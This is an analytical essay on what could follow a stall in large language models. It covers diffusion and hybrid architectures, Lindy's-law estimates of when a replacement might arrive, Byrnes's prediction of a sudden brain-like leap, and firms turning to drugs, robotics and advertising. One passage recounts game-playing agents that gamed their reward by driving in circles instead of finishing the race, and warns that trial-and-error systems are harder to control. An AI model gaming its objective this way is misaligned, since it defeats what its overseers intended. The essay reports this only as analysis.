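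Diffusion language models change the training objective instead. The model learns to fill in hidden tokens in a passage using the words on both sides. To write an answer, it starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at once over several rounds. Some versions can also revise earlier choices. This avoids one of LeCun's complaints about LLMs, that they commit to each token before writing the next. LLaDA, a diffusion model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as Llama 3 models of that size on many tests. It is also a transformer, but one that can use later tokens as well as earlier ones.

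### When a change becomes a replacement

By a strict definition of the transformer, three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 already use something else. Few of its users would notice the difference. The change also wouldn't satisfy any of the critics in this section, because Qwen3.5's developers still pretrained it to predict the next token, then post-trained it and froze its weights.

| Design | What changes | What stays |
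|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Part of each layer | Attention, next-token prediction, frozen weights |
| Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 | Most attention layers | Next-token prediction, frozen weights |
| xLSTM 7B | Every attention layer | Next-token prediction, frozen weights |
| Diffusion language models | The objective | Transformer, text as data, frozen weights |
| V-JEPA 2 | The objective and the data | Transformer, frozen weights |
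| A continual learner | Frozen weights | Possibly everything else |

It is more useful to define a paradigm change by how much of a developer's existing work would carry over. A firm that switches to a hybrid can keep its training text, its post-training methods and most of what it knows about scaling. Researchers have even turned trained transformers into hybrids without pretraining them again. A system that learned entirely from its own experience would replace the paradigm, even if it consisted only of standard transformer layers, because most of the text and much of that knowledge would become useless. An LLM with no attention at all would be a new architecture within the current paradigm.

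Practical pressures favour small changes to existing designs. Barber points out that testing a new kind of attention is practical if it runs 10% slower than the old one, but probably not if it runs ten times slower. Someone therefore has to write fast code for a new design before knowing whether it is worth having. Designs that resemble existing ones can reuse much of that code, so researchers may be overlooking better designs that differ more.

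In Patel and Han's study, better model recipes saved much less compute than better data did. That might suggest the transformer isn't holding models back badly, but nearly all the recipes were variations on it, so the study doesn't rule out a large gain from something quite different. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to look for new architectures.

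## How quickly a replacement method could arrive

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks the wait for a new method might be short even if LLMs stopped improving before anyone found the big ideas that Hassabis suspects are missing. In May 2026 he argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even people who think LLMs will never match human intelligence have no good reason to think human-level AI is far away.

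He argues that breakthroughs in AI have come often enough that another could arrive within a few years, that the computing power to scale up a new method already exists, and that leading firms have proposals "lying around" that they would try if scaling LLMs stopped working. In his view, after a few months of confusion, progress would continue from wherever LLMs had stopped, at about the same rate.

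### Nine more years of the transformer

Alexander's estimate of the wait relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Suppose the transformer has been the leading method for $a$ years and will lead for $T$ years in total. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, then $a/T$, the share that has already passed, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The transformer lasts at least $t$ more years if $T$ is at least $a+t$, which means that the share already passed is at most $a/(a+t)$. The probability is therefore

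$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen.

| Within | Chance of an advance as big as the transformer | Chance of an advance as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 6% |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 9 years | 50% | 36% |
| 16 years | 64% | 50% |
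| 27 years | 75% | 63% |

Even someone who thinks AI needs another idea as big as the transformer should give that idea a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Alexander points out that three years is also about how soon people who think LLMs are enough expect human-level AI.

This is a good reply to anyone who is sure the wait will be long, but it's little reason to expect a short one, because the formula gives the same 25% chance that the wait will last more than 27 years. The 90% interval runs from six months to 171 years, as we should expect from a forecast based on one data point.

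### What the clock should measure

The answer also depends on which past breakthrough the wait is measured from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, and chain-of-thought reasoning, from 2024. The median wait for another advance like the multi-layer perceptron is 59 years, compared with two years for one like chain-of-thought reasoning. If LLMs mainly need a way to keep learning after release, the missing idea might be no bigger than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Alexander dates to 2022, and the median wait would be four years.

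The next big idea might also solve the wrong problem. Diffusion models, for example, transformed image generation after 2020 but didn't help chatbots learn from experience.

More than one idea may be missing, too. Lindy's formula also follows from assuming that breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate. In the simplest version of that assumption, the chance of two breakthroughs within a given time is the square of the chance of one. For two advances as big as the transformer, that gives a 6% chance within three years and 25% within nine, with a median wait of about 22 years.

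Alexander considers the objection that the easy ideas have already been found. He replies that growing fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has been adding them unusually fast. If the amount of research grows by 20% a year, researchers would do as much work in the next 3.2 years as in the nine since 2017. Measuring the wait for the next breakthrough in work instead of years would therefore lower the median from nine years to 3.2. For the median to return to nine, the breakthrough would have to take about five times as much work as the 3.2-year estimate implies.

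But most of these researchers are improving LLMs. Alexander expects leading firms to avoid risky alternatives as long as scaling works, so the number of people looking for a replacement may have grown much more slowly than the field. An Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out that after a stall, every firm could start looking for one at about the same time. A calculation based on the past nine years could then underestimate progress toward a replacement after a stall and overestimate it before.

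### Whether the data centres would be any use

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. He is clearly right about computing power. OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, or 0.03% of what it used for GPT-6 Astra.

Computing power wasn't the only cause of the delay, though. GPT-3 came out about halfway between the transformer and ChatGPT, and OpenAI then took another two and a half years to turn its models into a popular product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was an important part of that work, and Alexander lists it as a separate landmark. A new method might also need a second idea before it was very useful, however many chips were available.

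The chips might also be badly suited to the new method. AI chips are fast because they do huge numbers of multiplications at once, and a method with many steps that depend on one another would leave most of each chip idle. If it got only 1% as much useful work out of the same hardware, the equivalent of Astra's training run would be $10^{25}$ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took. That is still enough for a firm to test a promising method at a respectable scale. Hardware is a bigger obstacle to discovering such a method, because researchers rarely test designs that run very slowly on existing chips.

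Some methods would need new data as well. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The best data for improving them is first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text. Start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook and do laundry. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, even though it could download most of its text.

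### Proposals lying around

Continual learning is a good test of whether firms have untried methods they could turn to. Sutskever has agreed that its absence is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic about solving it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes recent papers that propose ways for an LLM to keep updating its weights, though no frontier model was using any of them.

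Firms may have left published methods unused for commercial reasons. Another of Alexander's readers argued that continual learning isn't worth scaling up while developers release a new model every few months, because each customer would have to start again with every upgrade. If upgrades stopped bringing much improvement, this objection would mostly disappear. But a published method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and nobody will know how many fail until someone pays to test them.

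OpenAI's recent history offers some evidence about the "few months of confusion". The firm released its first reasoning model in September 2024, two months before journalists reported that pretraining was disappointing. The next source of progress was ready before most people knew the old one was faltering, as Alexander would predict. However, reasoning training was an addition to the existing method, and OpenAI could apply it to a base model it already had.

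Pretraining took much longer to recover. OpenAI went 33 months without a large fall in loss in its main series of models, even though it had used pretraining for years and knew how to measure it. It may not have tried very hard for part of that time, since reasoning models were improving quickly. Still, "a few months" looks optimistic for a method that no firm has scaled up.

### Byrnes and the sudden leap

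Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, agrees with Alexander that the limits of LLMs are no reason to relax, but disagrees with him about nearly everything that would happen next.

Byrnes thinks LLMs will never be able to do some important things, such as start a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. He used to call this a plateau, but withdrew the word in a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) because LLMs might keep improving at other things indefinitely. He compares LLMs to chess engines, which get stronger with every version but can still only play chess. In the terms used earlier, he predicts a capability stall in certain fields.

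He expects the replacement to work more like a brain. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, starts from the fact that the human brain can invent science and run companies, although evolution never trained it for either. Its learning algorithm also has to be simple enough for the genome to specify. He infers that researchers could discover a fairly simple algorithm that learns from its own experience instead of imitating human text. His guesses about it are extreme:

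- It would need about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train LLMs in 2022, so one gaming graphics card might be enough.
- Getting from the first clearly impressive system to one far beyond human ability would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research.
- That would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

The second guess follows from the lack of imitation. An LLM becomes useful quickly by imitating human writing, but Byrnes thinks it then runs into the limits of human knowledge. A system that learns from scratch has no such head start, so most of the work is in reaching human level. Once it does, he thinks it will keep improving, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and went straight past the best human players.

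If Byrnes is right about computing power, Alexander's second premise hardly matters. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, so Astra's budget would be enough for 50,000 such runs. Computing power would then not be holding this method back, and more data centres wouldn't bring it much closer. Byrnes forecasts that it will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", which he presents as little more than a guess.

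The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but weak evidence that the algorithm is simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the code for a basic transformer takes a few hundred lines, so an algorithm could fit in the genome and still be thousands of times more complicated than a transformer. Byrnes acknowledges that after decades of work and billions of dollars, neuroscientists still have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex. He also concedes that sudden leaps are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, though he gives a few examples of such leaps, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Unlike AlphaZero, a system learning to run a company would not have perfect rules or be able to play millions of games against itself.

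The danger he describes would remain even if the leap were less sudden. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that LLMs pick up something close to ordinary human values from their training text, and that a system trained purely by trial and error would not. In OpenAI's early days, its researchers trained agents to play a boat-racing game. The agents learned to score points by driving in circles and never finished the race. The same fault would be very serious in a system that ran a hospital. A stall in LLMs could therefore shift research towards methods that are harder to control, whether those methods take three years or thirty to arrive.

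### The companies already looking

Several researchers have left large AI firms to build alternatives, and some of the firms they left are doing the same.

| Organisation | Method | Money raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict compressed descriptions (JEPA) | $1.03 billion | Research papers |
| World Labs | World models that generate and reconstruct 3D scenes | $1 billion in 2026 | Marble, a product, and Atlas, a newer model |
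| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product yet |
| Safe Superintelligence | Largely undisclosed | About $3 billion by April 2025 | Little disclosed |
| Unreasonable Labs | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | Scientific design proposals |
| Google DeepMind | Genie 3, an interactive world model | Google's own budget | Scenes that last a few minutes |
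| OpenAI | New architectures, under Noam Shazeer | OpenAI's own budget | None announced |

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, told an audience in July that LLMs are a dead end. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), in May, papers from researchers close to him supported JEPA's training target but also found that current models are brittle. AMI raised its money with no plan to generate revenue. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on. The companies may be keeping quiet so that competitors can't copy them, but this also makes progress hard to judge.

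World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has more results to show. *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs and generate up to a minute of video with precise control of the camera. The company says that Atlas beats specialised models at 3D reconstruction and improves with more training compute. Atlas is also a transformer, so if this kind of world model replaced LLMs, developers could keep much of their hardware and code, which would support Alexander's case. But Atlas shows only that the method makes good scenes, which isn't much evidence that it could do the work LLMs do now.

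Genie 3 has the same weakness. An AI agent can walk and jump around the scenes Genie 3 generates, but can't do anything much more complicated.

David Silver ran DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 until 2026 and worked on AlphaZero. At Ineffable Intelligence, he wants to get results like AlphaZero's outside games, with a system that learns everything from its own experience. His project is the closest of these to the method Byrnes expects. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has said much less about its plans. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, has raised about 1% as much as the others in the table that have outside investors.

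OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had hired Shazeer from Google DeepMind, where he helped lead the work on Gemini. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* reports that he will lead research on architectures. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI* (2026), he will also keep improving the transformer, so OpenAI isn't abandoning its current method. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Nvidia hired the team of Ashish Vaswani, another of the transformer's inventors. Large firms evidently want to employ the people most likely to find a successor to the transformer.

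The five start-ups' funding comes to about $6 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in two months of 2026. With so little funding, their lack of success is only weak evidence that no better method exists. A large firm could fund a search several times larger without spending much of its budget.

### LLMs as researchers

AI might also speed up the search for a new method. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that the team tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, and was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing. If AI also doubled the pace of the search for a new method, the Lindy median would fall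 from nine years to four and a half.

That is a big assumption. METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, most of which build on a method that already works. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search only as much as other research tools do, such as Google and PyTorch, a popular programming library for AI. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time even if its solution isn't complicated. Seventeen months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it, and Claude contributed one of the central ideas. No programming library has ever done that, so Byrnes's comparison now seems to greatly understate how much LLMs could help.

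Mathematics still has an advantage over AI research, because software can check a proof completely. A researcher can measure whether a new design lowers the loss of a small model, but can't be sure that the improvement will hold in a model a thousand times larger. Models also make elementary mistakes in this kind of work, as Astra did in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

A stall in LLMs would limit how good these assistants could get, though firms could still run thousands of copies of the best ones. The assistants would probably be most useful for testing existing proposals. That makes it more likely that an addition to LLMs would arrive quickly, but it would help less with finding ideas nobody has had yet.

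### From Dota to ChatGPT

Two leading AI firms, OpenAI and DeepMind, have already changed methods once. In the 2010s, they were best known for reinforcement learning in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019.

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. OpenAI built its first GPT model within a year, while the Dota project was still running, and released GPT-3 in 2020. DeepMind took longer and announced Gopher, its first very large language model, in December 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group five months later to catch up. So these firms took between three and six years to move to a published method, depending on whether we count to GPT-3 or to the merger.

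Much of OpenAI's work on games carried over to language models. It had used about $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train its Dota agents, so it already knew how to manage a training run about a fifth the size of GPT-3's. It had also published PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2017, and used it to train both the Dota agents and the models that led to ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had first tried learning from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games. The trained agents and the games were of no use for building language models.

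This precedent counts against Alexander's fourth premise. The first GPT models didn't continue from where the game-playing agents had stopped. They couldn't play Dota or Go at all, and they were mediocre writers for several years. Progress was smoother within LLMs, when developers added human feedback and then reasoning to models that already worked. If the missing idea is another addition of that kind, progress might resume within a year or two of a stall. A replacement for LLMs would probably start out worse than them at most things, and the precedent suggests it would take several years to catch up after somebody found it. More computing power should shorten that period, but a shortage of data could lengthen it.

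The precedent also differs from a stall because these firms turned to language models while reinforcement learning was still working. They moved because something better had appeared, so they never had to search for a replacement with nothing to fall back on. AI's longest wait on Alexander's list, the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, is closer to that situation, though researchers then had far less computing power and money.

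In an interview with Liron Shapira, Byrnes says reinforcement learning became "a forgotten backwater", even though developers now rely on it for post-training. Among the firms, Google lost the most ground, although its own researchers had invented the transformer. Shazeer and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, had also pushed for a chatbot at Google before ChatGPT existed. According to Quartz (2026), Google chose not to pursue the idea aggressively, and the two left to found Character.AI. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back, but he stayed less than two years.

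## Whether leading firms could turn to other products

A firm whose LLMs stopped improving could use what it already owns to sell something else instead of waiting for a new method. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described such a fallback on an October 2025 earnings call (Meta, 2025). He said that if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, took longer than optimists expect, Meta would "use the extra compute to accelerate our core business". In the worst case, it would build data centres more slowly until it needed all the capacity it had.

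The general argument has four premises:

1. Leading AI firms own things that are useful beyond LLMs, including data centres, researchers, data and customers.
2. Some world-changing products don't need better LLMs.
3. These firms could build those products.
4. They would choose to.

Most people who argue that leading firms could turn to other products defend only the claim that the firms would survive. Meta's core business is advertising, and better adverts would keep it rich without changing the world much. In MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, a security researcher who thinks LLMs have reached their limits, or soon will, argues that losing $100 billion on AI wouldn't kill any big technology company, because its rivals would have lost similar amounts and it could look for another subscription to sell. That could be true even if nothing the company sold afterwards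 mattered to anyone else.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has the most detailed plan. His article *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg* imagines what Meta's chief executive should have told investors in the summer of 2026. Meta would leave chatbots to OpenAI and Anthropic and rent out part of its computing power on short contracts that it could end at any time. It would take the chips back only when it could earn more by using them itself. Thompson expects it to do so through advertising.

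In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini treats a plateau as one of two futures that people should take seriously. In that future, LLMs get cheaper and faster and spread into more products. He thinks this would be a "Big Deal" but wouldn't change the future of humanity.

### Three kinds of product

"Other products" can mean new uses for models at their present ability, such as an assistant that handles insurance claims. It can also mean specialised AI trained for one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or driving a car, or businesses that need no advance in AI, such as cloud computing, advertising or phones. Whether each would remain viable depends on what has stalled.

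| What stalls in LLMs | New uses for present models | Specialised AI | Businesses that need no AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Survive | Survives | Survive |
| Capability | Survive, but only for work that models can already do | Survives, unless the cause is a flaw in attention | Survive |
| Supply of text | Survive | Survives, because it learns from other data | Survive |
| Supply of chips or electricity | Suffer, because every answer uses computing power | Mostly survives | Cloud firms can't grow, but can charge more |
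| Economic return | Survive where customers already pay enough | Suffers, because it loses money for years | Advertising and phones survive, but the cloud loses AI customers |

Work on specialised AI could mostly continue through a chip shortage because it uses so few chips. Google DeepMind trained its protein model AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. If the processors ran at 40% of full speed, the training took roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about 1/300,000 of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. ESM3, a much larger protein model from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, took about $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousandth of Astra's total.

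Specialised AI couldn't fill the data centres that firms have built for LLMs. Computing power is the most expensive thing these firms own, but a protein model, for example, needs very little of it and also needs laboratory measurements, which the firms mostly don't have.

### Attention without words

AlphaFold 2 uses attention but contains no language model. Its input is a protein's sequence of amino acids, along with similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Attention layers compare positions and sequences to detect such patterns, and the rest of the network turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates. DeepMind trained it mainly on about 170,000 protein structures measured in laboratories, so a shortage of web text would not affect it.

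A limit of the transformer might also affect protein models, depending on the limit. Frozen weights hardly matter, because proteins obey the same physics after a model's release as before. The fixed number of steps per token is also less of a problem, because AlphaFold 2 feeds its own output back through the network several times. The computation needed to compare every part of the input with every other part would still be a problem, and very large proteins already take a lot of computation to predict.

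Only some weather models use attention. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, passes information between neighbouring points on a globe without it, while its successor GenCast uses it. If attention turned out to have a serious flaw, forecasters could return to GraphCast's design and lose some accuracy. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that shares a parent with Google, has published attention-based models that predict where other cars and pedestrians will go. Roads change in ways that proteins don't, so frozen weights are more of a handicap for driving, though Waymo can retrain its software and update the whole fleet.

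Meta's advertising business also depends on large AI models. Zuckerberg told investors that "three giant transformers" run the recommendations on Facebook, on Instagram and in Meta's adverts. They learn from what people watch and click, and Meta's 3.6 billion daily users produce more of that data every day. In a July 2026 update to investors (Meta, 2026), finance chief Susan Li said that Meta had begun pretraining a large model on recommendation data and that its scaling laws looked healthy. If that scaling stalled, Meta would lose future improvements, but its adverts would work as well as they do now.

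### Freezing every model in December 2026

If nobody could train a better general-purpose model from December 2026 onwards, firms could still run their existing models, make them cheaper, write better software around them, and train specialised systems.

| Firm | New uses for present models | Specialised AI | Without any advance in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Assistants in Search, Gmail and Android | Driverless taxis, drug design, weather forecasts | Search advertising, cloud, phones |
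| Meta | Agents that shop, or answer a business's customers | Models that rank posts and adverts | Advertising, simpler glasses, rented computing power |
| OpenAI | Office and coding agents, a device built around its models | Biology models, perhaps robots | Adverts beside ChatGPT's answers |
| Anthropic | Coding, office and laboratory agents | Perhaps biology models | Very little |
| Nvidia | Software that helps customers run agents | Models for robots and cars | Chips for games, simulation and cars |

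The work in the first column would keep developers busy for years. Better software can make a model much more useful without changing the model itself, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. When Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2 on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, the model met about 82% of the criteria. Software that caught even half of the remaining faults would save people a lot of checking, but nobody knows how many it could catch without a better model.

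Carlini wrote his plateau scenario in March 2025, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4.5. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof. If progress stopped today, the world would still have far more capable models than he had in mind, so his judgement that a plateau wouldn't change humanity's future is harder to accept now. His own comparison with the space programme also supports this view. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in seven years and then fell by half, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. But the programme's more ordinary descendants still changed daily life, and Carlini adds that half of the modern world wouldn't work without satellites.

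The firms that trained the models might not get much of the money, though. Meta needed about 18 months to go from a failed model to one near the frontier, while other firms' models were still improving. If progress stalled, firms that were behind would catch up sooner, and several would be selling nearly the same product. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models. Customers would benefit, as would companies that build products on other firms' models.

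When journalists reported in November 2024 that pretraining was disappointing, Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* quoted Timothy Martin of Yseop, which makes writing software for the life sciences, as saying that existing models were already "quite good, and we can do a lot with them". Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had never heard a chief information officer ask for a model with 10 trillion parameters instead of 8 trillion. Chief information officers wanted lower costs and fewer invented facts. Martin did think a slowdown would be a big deal for anyone trying to build human-level AI, as most of the firms in the table are.

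### Google's other AI

Google and its parent company, Alphabet, have expanded further beyond chatbots than any other leading AI firm. Google's DeepMind lab has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one known to science at the time. Finding a single structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on predicting protein structures. DeepMind's weather model, GenCast, beat Europe's leading model on 97% of 1,320 measures of forecasting skill. It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip.

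These results are good evidence that at least one leading firm can build important AI products without better LLMs, but much weaker evidence that such products can replace the income from LLMs. DeepMind gives away the protein structures. Most people get their weather forecasts free, and governments pay for much of the work behind them.

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021, is trying to earn money from the same research by designing drugs. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion if the drugs succeed. Lilly and Novartis paid $82.5 million up front, about as much as Alphabet's revenue every two hours that year.

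Waymo is further along, but Google started the project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public, in Phoenix, only in 2020. For 2024, Alphabet reported revenue of $1.65 billion and an operating loss of $4.4 billion from Waymo, Isomorphic and its other ventures combined. That revenue was less than half a percent of Alphabet's $350 billion total.

Alphabet paid for Waymo's development out of search advertising, and could continue to do so if LLMs stalled. A stall wouldn't obviously speed up the work, because Waymo needs cars, depots and permission from each city, and idle AI chips can't provide any of them. Success in one area also does little for the next. As Transformer points out, a Waymo can drive but couldn't write a magazine article, and it still sometimes drives in circles for no apparent reason. A firm would therefore have to repeat most of the work for each new product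 of this kind.

### How long a drug takes

Drugs designed with AI can be slow to reach the market. Insilico Medicine, which develops such drugs, announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib had begun on 9 September. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take another three to four years if things go well.

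Insilico began the project in 2019, so approval in 2029 or 2030 would take ten or eleven years. The company's software helped choose the protein to target and the molecule, which took about 18 months. Safety studies and patient trials would account for almost all the rest. Even if the software had finished in a day, the drug would still have needed about nine years.

If a firm responded to a stall in 2027 by starting to design drugs, it would have its first one on sale around 2037 at Insilico's pace. It would also need several candidates, because most fail before Phase 3 trials and only about half of those that enter Phase 3 win approval. AI might improve those odds by choosing better targets, but one drug in one Phase 3 trial is too little evidence to judge. A firm that depends on its next round of funding probably can't wait ten years for a product, though Alphabet can.

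### OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

OpenAI bought io, a hardware company founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in 2025, and began testing adverts in ChatGPT early in 2026. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay on an AI safety forum, interprets its behaviour as that of a company "desperate to find a way of monetising its models". But a confident firm might do the same, since training runs cost billions whether or not success is close. A stall could affect both ventures because they depend on the models: the device is meant to run them, and people see the adverts only because they came to use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT became no better than a free rival, OpenAI would have to keep its users through habit, price or features, as a search engine does.

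OpenAI might use its present models in other fields, as it has already done in biology. With Retro Biosciences, a company that studies ageing, it further trained a small version of GPT-4o, mostly on proteins. In August 2025 they reported that proteins redesigned by the model were much better than the natural ones at starting to turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. In laboratory tests, some of the genes that mark stem cells were over 50 times as active as with the natural proteins. This kind of work could continue if general models stopped improving, but OpenAI would need about as long as anyone else to turn a laboratory result into a treatment.

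OpenAI has also tried robotics. In 2019 its researchers trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, but the firm closed the team within two years. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, explained that progress is fast where data is plentiful, which it wasn't in robotics. OpenAI has since returned to robotics, but its earlier retreat suggests that computing power and excellent researchers don't make up for missing data.

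Anthropic has stayed closer to its main product. Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, connects Claude to software that biologists use, such as electronic laboratory notebooks and the PubMed database of research papers. It would remain viable if LLMs stopped improving, but it is still a way to sell an LLM. Anthropic has no advertising business or line of devices, and it rents much of its computing power from other firms. After a stall, it would have to keep paying for chips under any long contract, unless it could find someone else to use them.

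Nvidia sells chips to nearly all these firms and has spent years developing products for robots. It makes small computers for them, simulators to train them in, and a family of open models called GR00T to control them. The first GR00T model combines a small vision-language model, which interprets a camera image and an instruction, with a transformer that generates the movements. It uses an LLM, though it doesn't need a very good one. But cars and robots brought in only $1.7 billion of Nvidia's $130.5 billion in revenue in the year to January 2025. If revenue from cars and robots grew by 50% a year, it would take almost 11 years to reach $130.5 billion.

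### What Meta did after Llama 4

Meta is the best test of whether a firm would choose to branch out, because its models fell behind while it had an excellent alternative. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, and reviewers widely considered it a failure. Kahn (2026) also reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted to using unreleased, specially tuned versions to get better benchmark scores.

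Meta's advertising business did very well without a leading model. Between July and September 2025, when the company had no new model to show, its advertising revenue was $50.1 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. People also spent 5% more time on Facebook because of better recommendations. Fortune (2025) quotes an analyst who liked Meta's prospects because the company depended less on its research than on using AI to attract users. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester disagreed, and thought Meta was set on building the most powerful models.

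Proulx was right about what Meta wanted. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. It offered researchers at rival firms pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang's team then spent nine months rebuilding Meta's software, model designs and data. But in March 2026 Meta set up a second AI group, more focused on products, which many people saw as a hedge against Wang's.

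The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta kept it small to test the new method before scaling it up, and claimed it could match an earlier Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) reported that a July update still trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on a coding test. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two larger models, trained at a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta found that the stronger model did better on unfamiliar tasks than its scores on familiar ones would predict, and attributed this to a bigger and better base model.

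Zuckerberg had committed most of the money before he could know any of this. In the podcast *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled preparing to spend $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025 and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. They hadn't seen the models yet. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Li warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

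How well Meta's Muse Wonder works is still disputed. *亚历山大王首次自曝*, an article from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), ranks the full version above Claude Fable 5.1 for overall intelligence. It also describes users who asked the model for a lava lamp, got a red cylinder, and accused Meta of training for benchmarks. The standard version is clearly behind Claude Fable 5.2. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 44 on its index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

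Meta could have sold computing power instead. Zuckerberg said in July that the company was getting many offers for its computing power at well above what it had paid. He preferred to use it to build AI because the margins are higher, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*. Meta could also have kept using other firms' models. By then, it was spending enough on them that Li listed this among the main reasons for rising costs.

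Meta moved money towards LLMs. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company spent $34.9 billion on data centres and equipment between July and September 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Meta said it would help pay for this by taking funds from Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division. Reality Labs had been an attempt at a world-changing product, important enough for Facebook to rename itself Meta in 2021. Although Meta was rich and had plenty of engineers and billions of customers, its years of trying to branch out had produced little except some increasingly popular glasses. Reality Labs' revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $431 million, compared with $59.4 billion from advertising.

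### When everyone stalls at once

Meta's choice shows that a firm with a good alternative to LLMs will still try to catch up when its rivals have better models. It is weaker evidence of what a firm would do in a general stall. Meta knew from its rivals' products that better models were possible, and copying or hiring could close the gap. If every firm stalled together, spending more on LLMs would be much less attractive.

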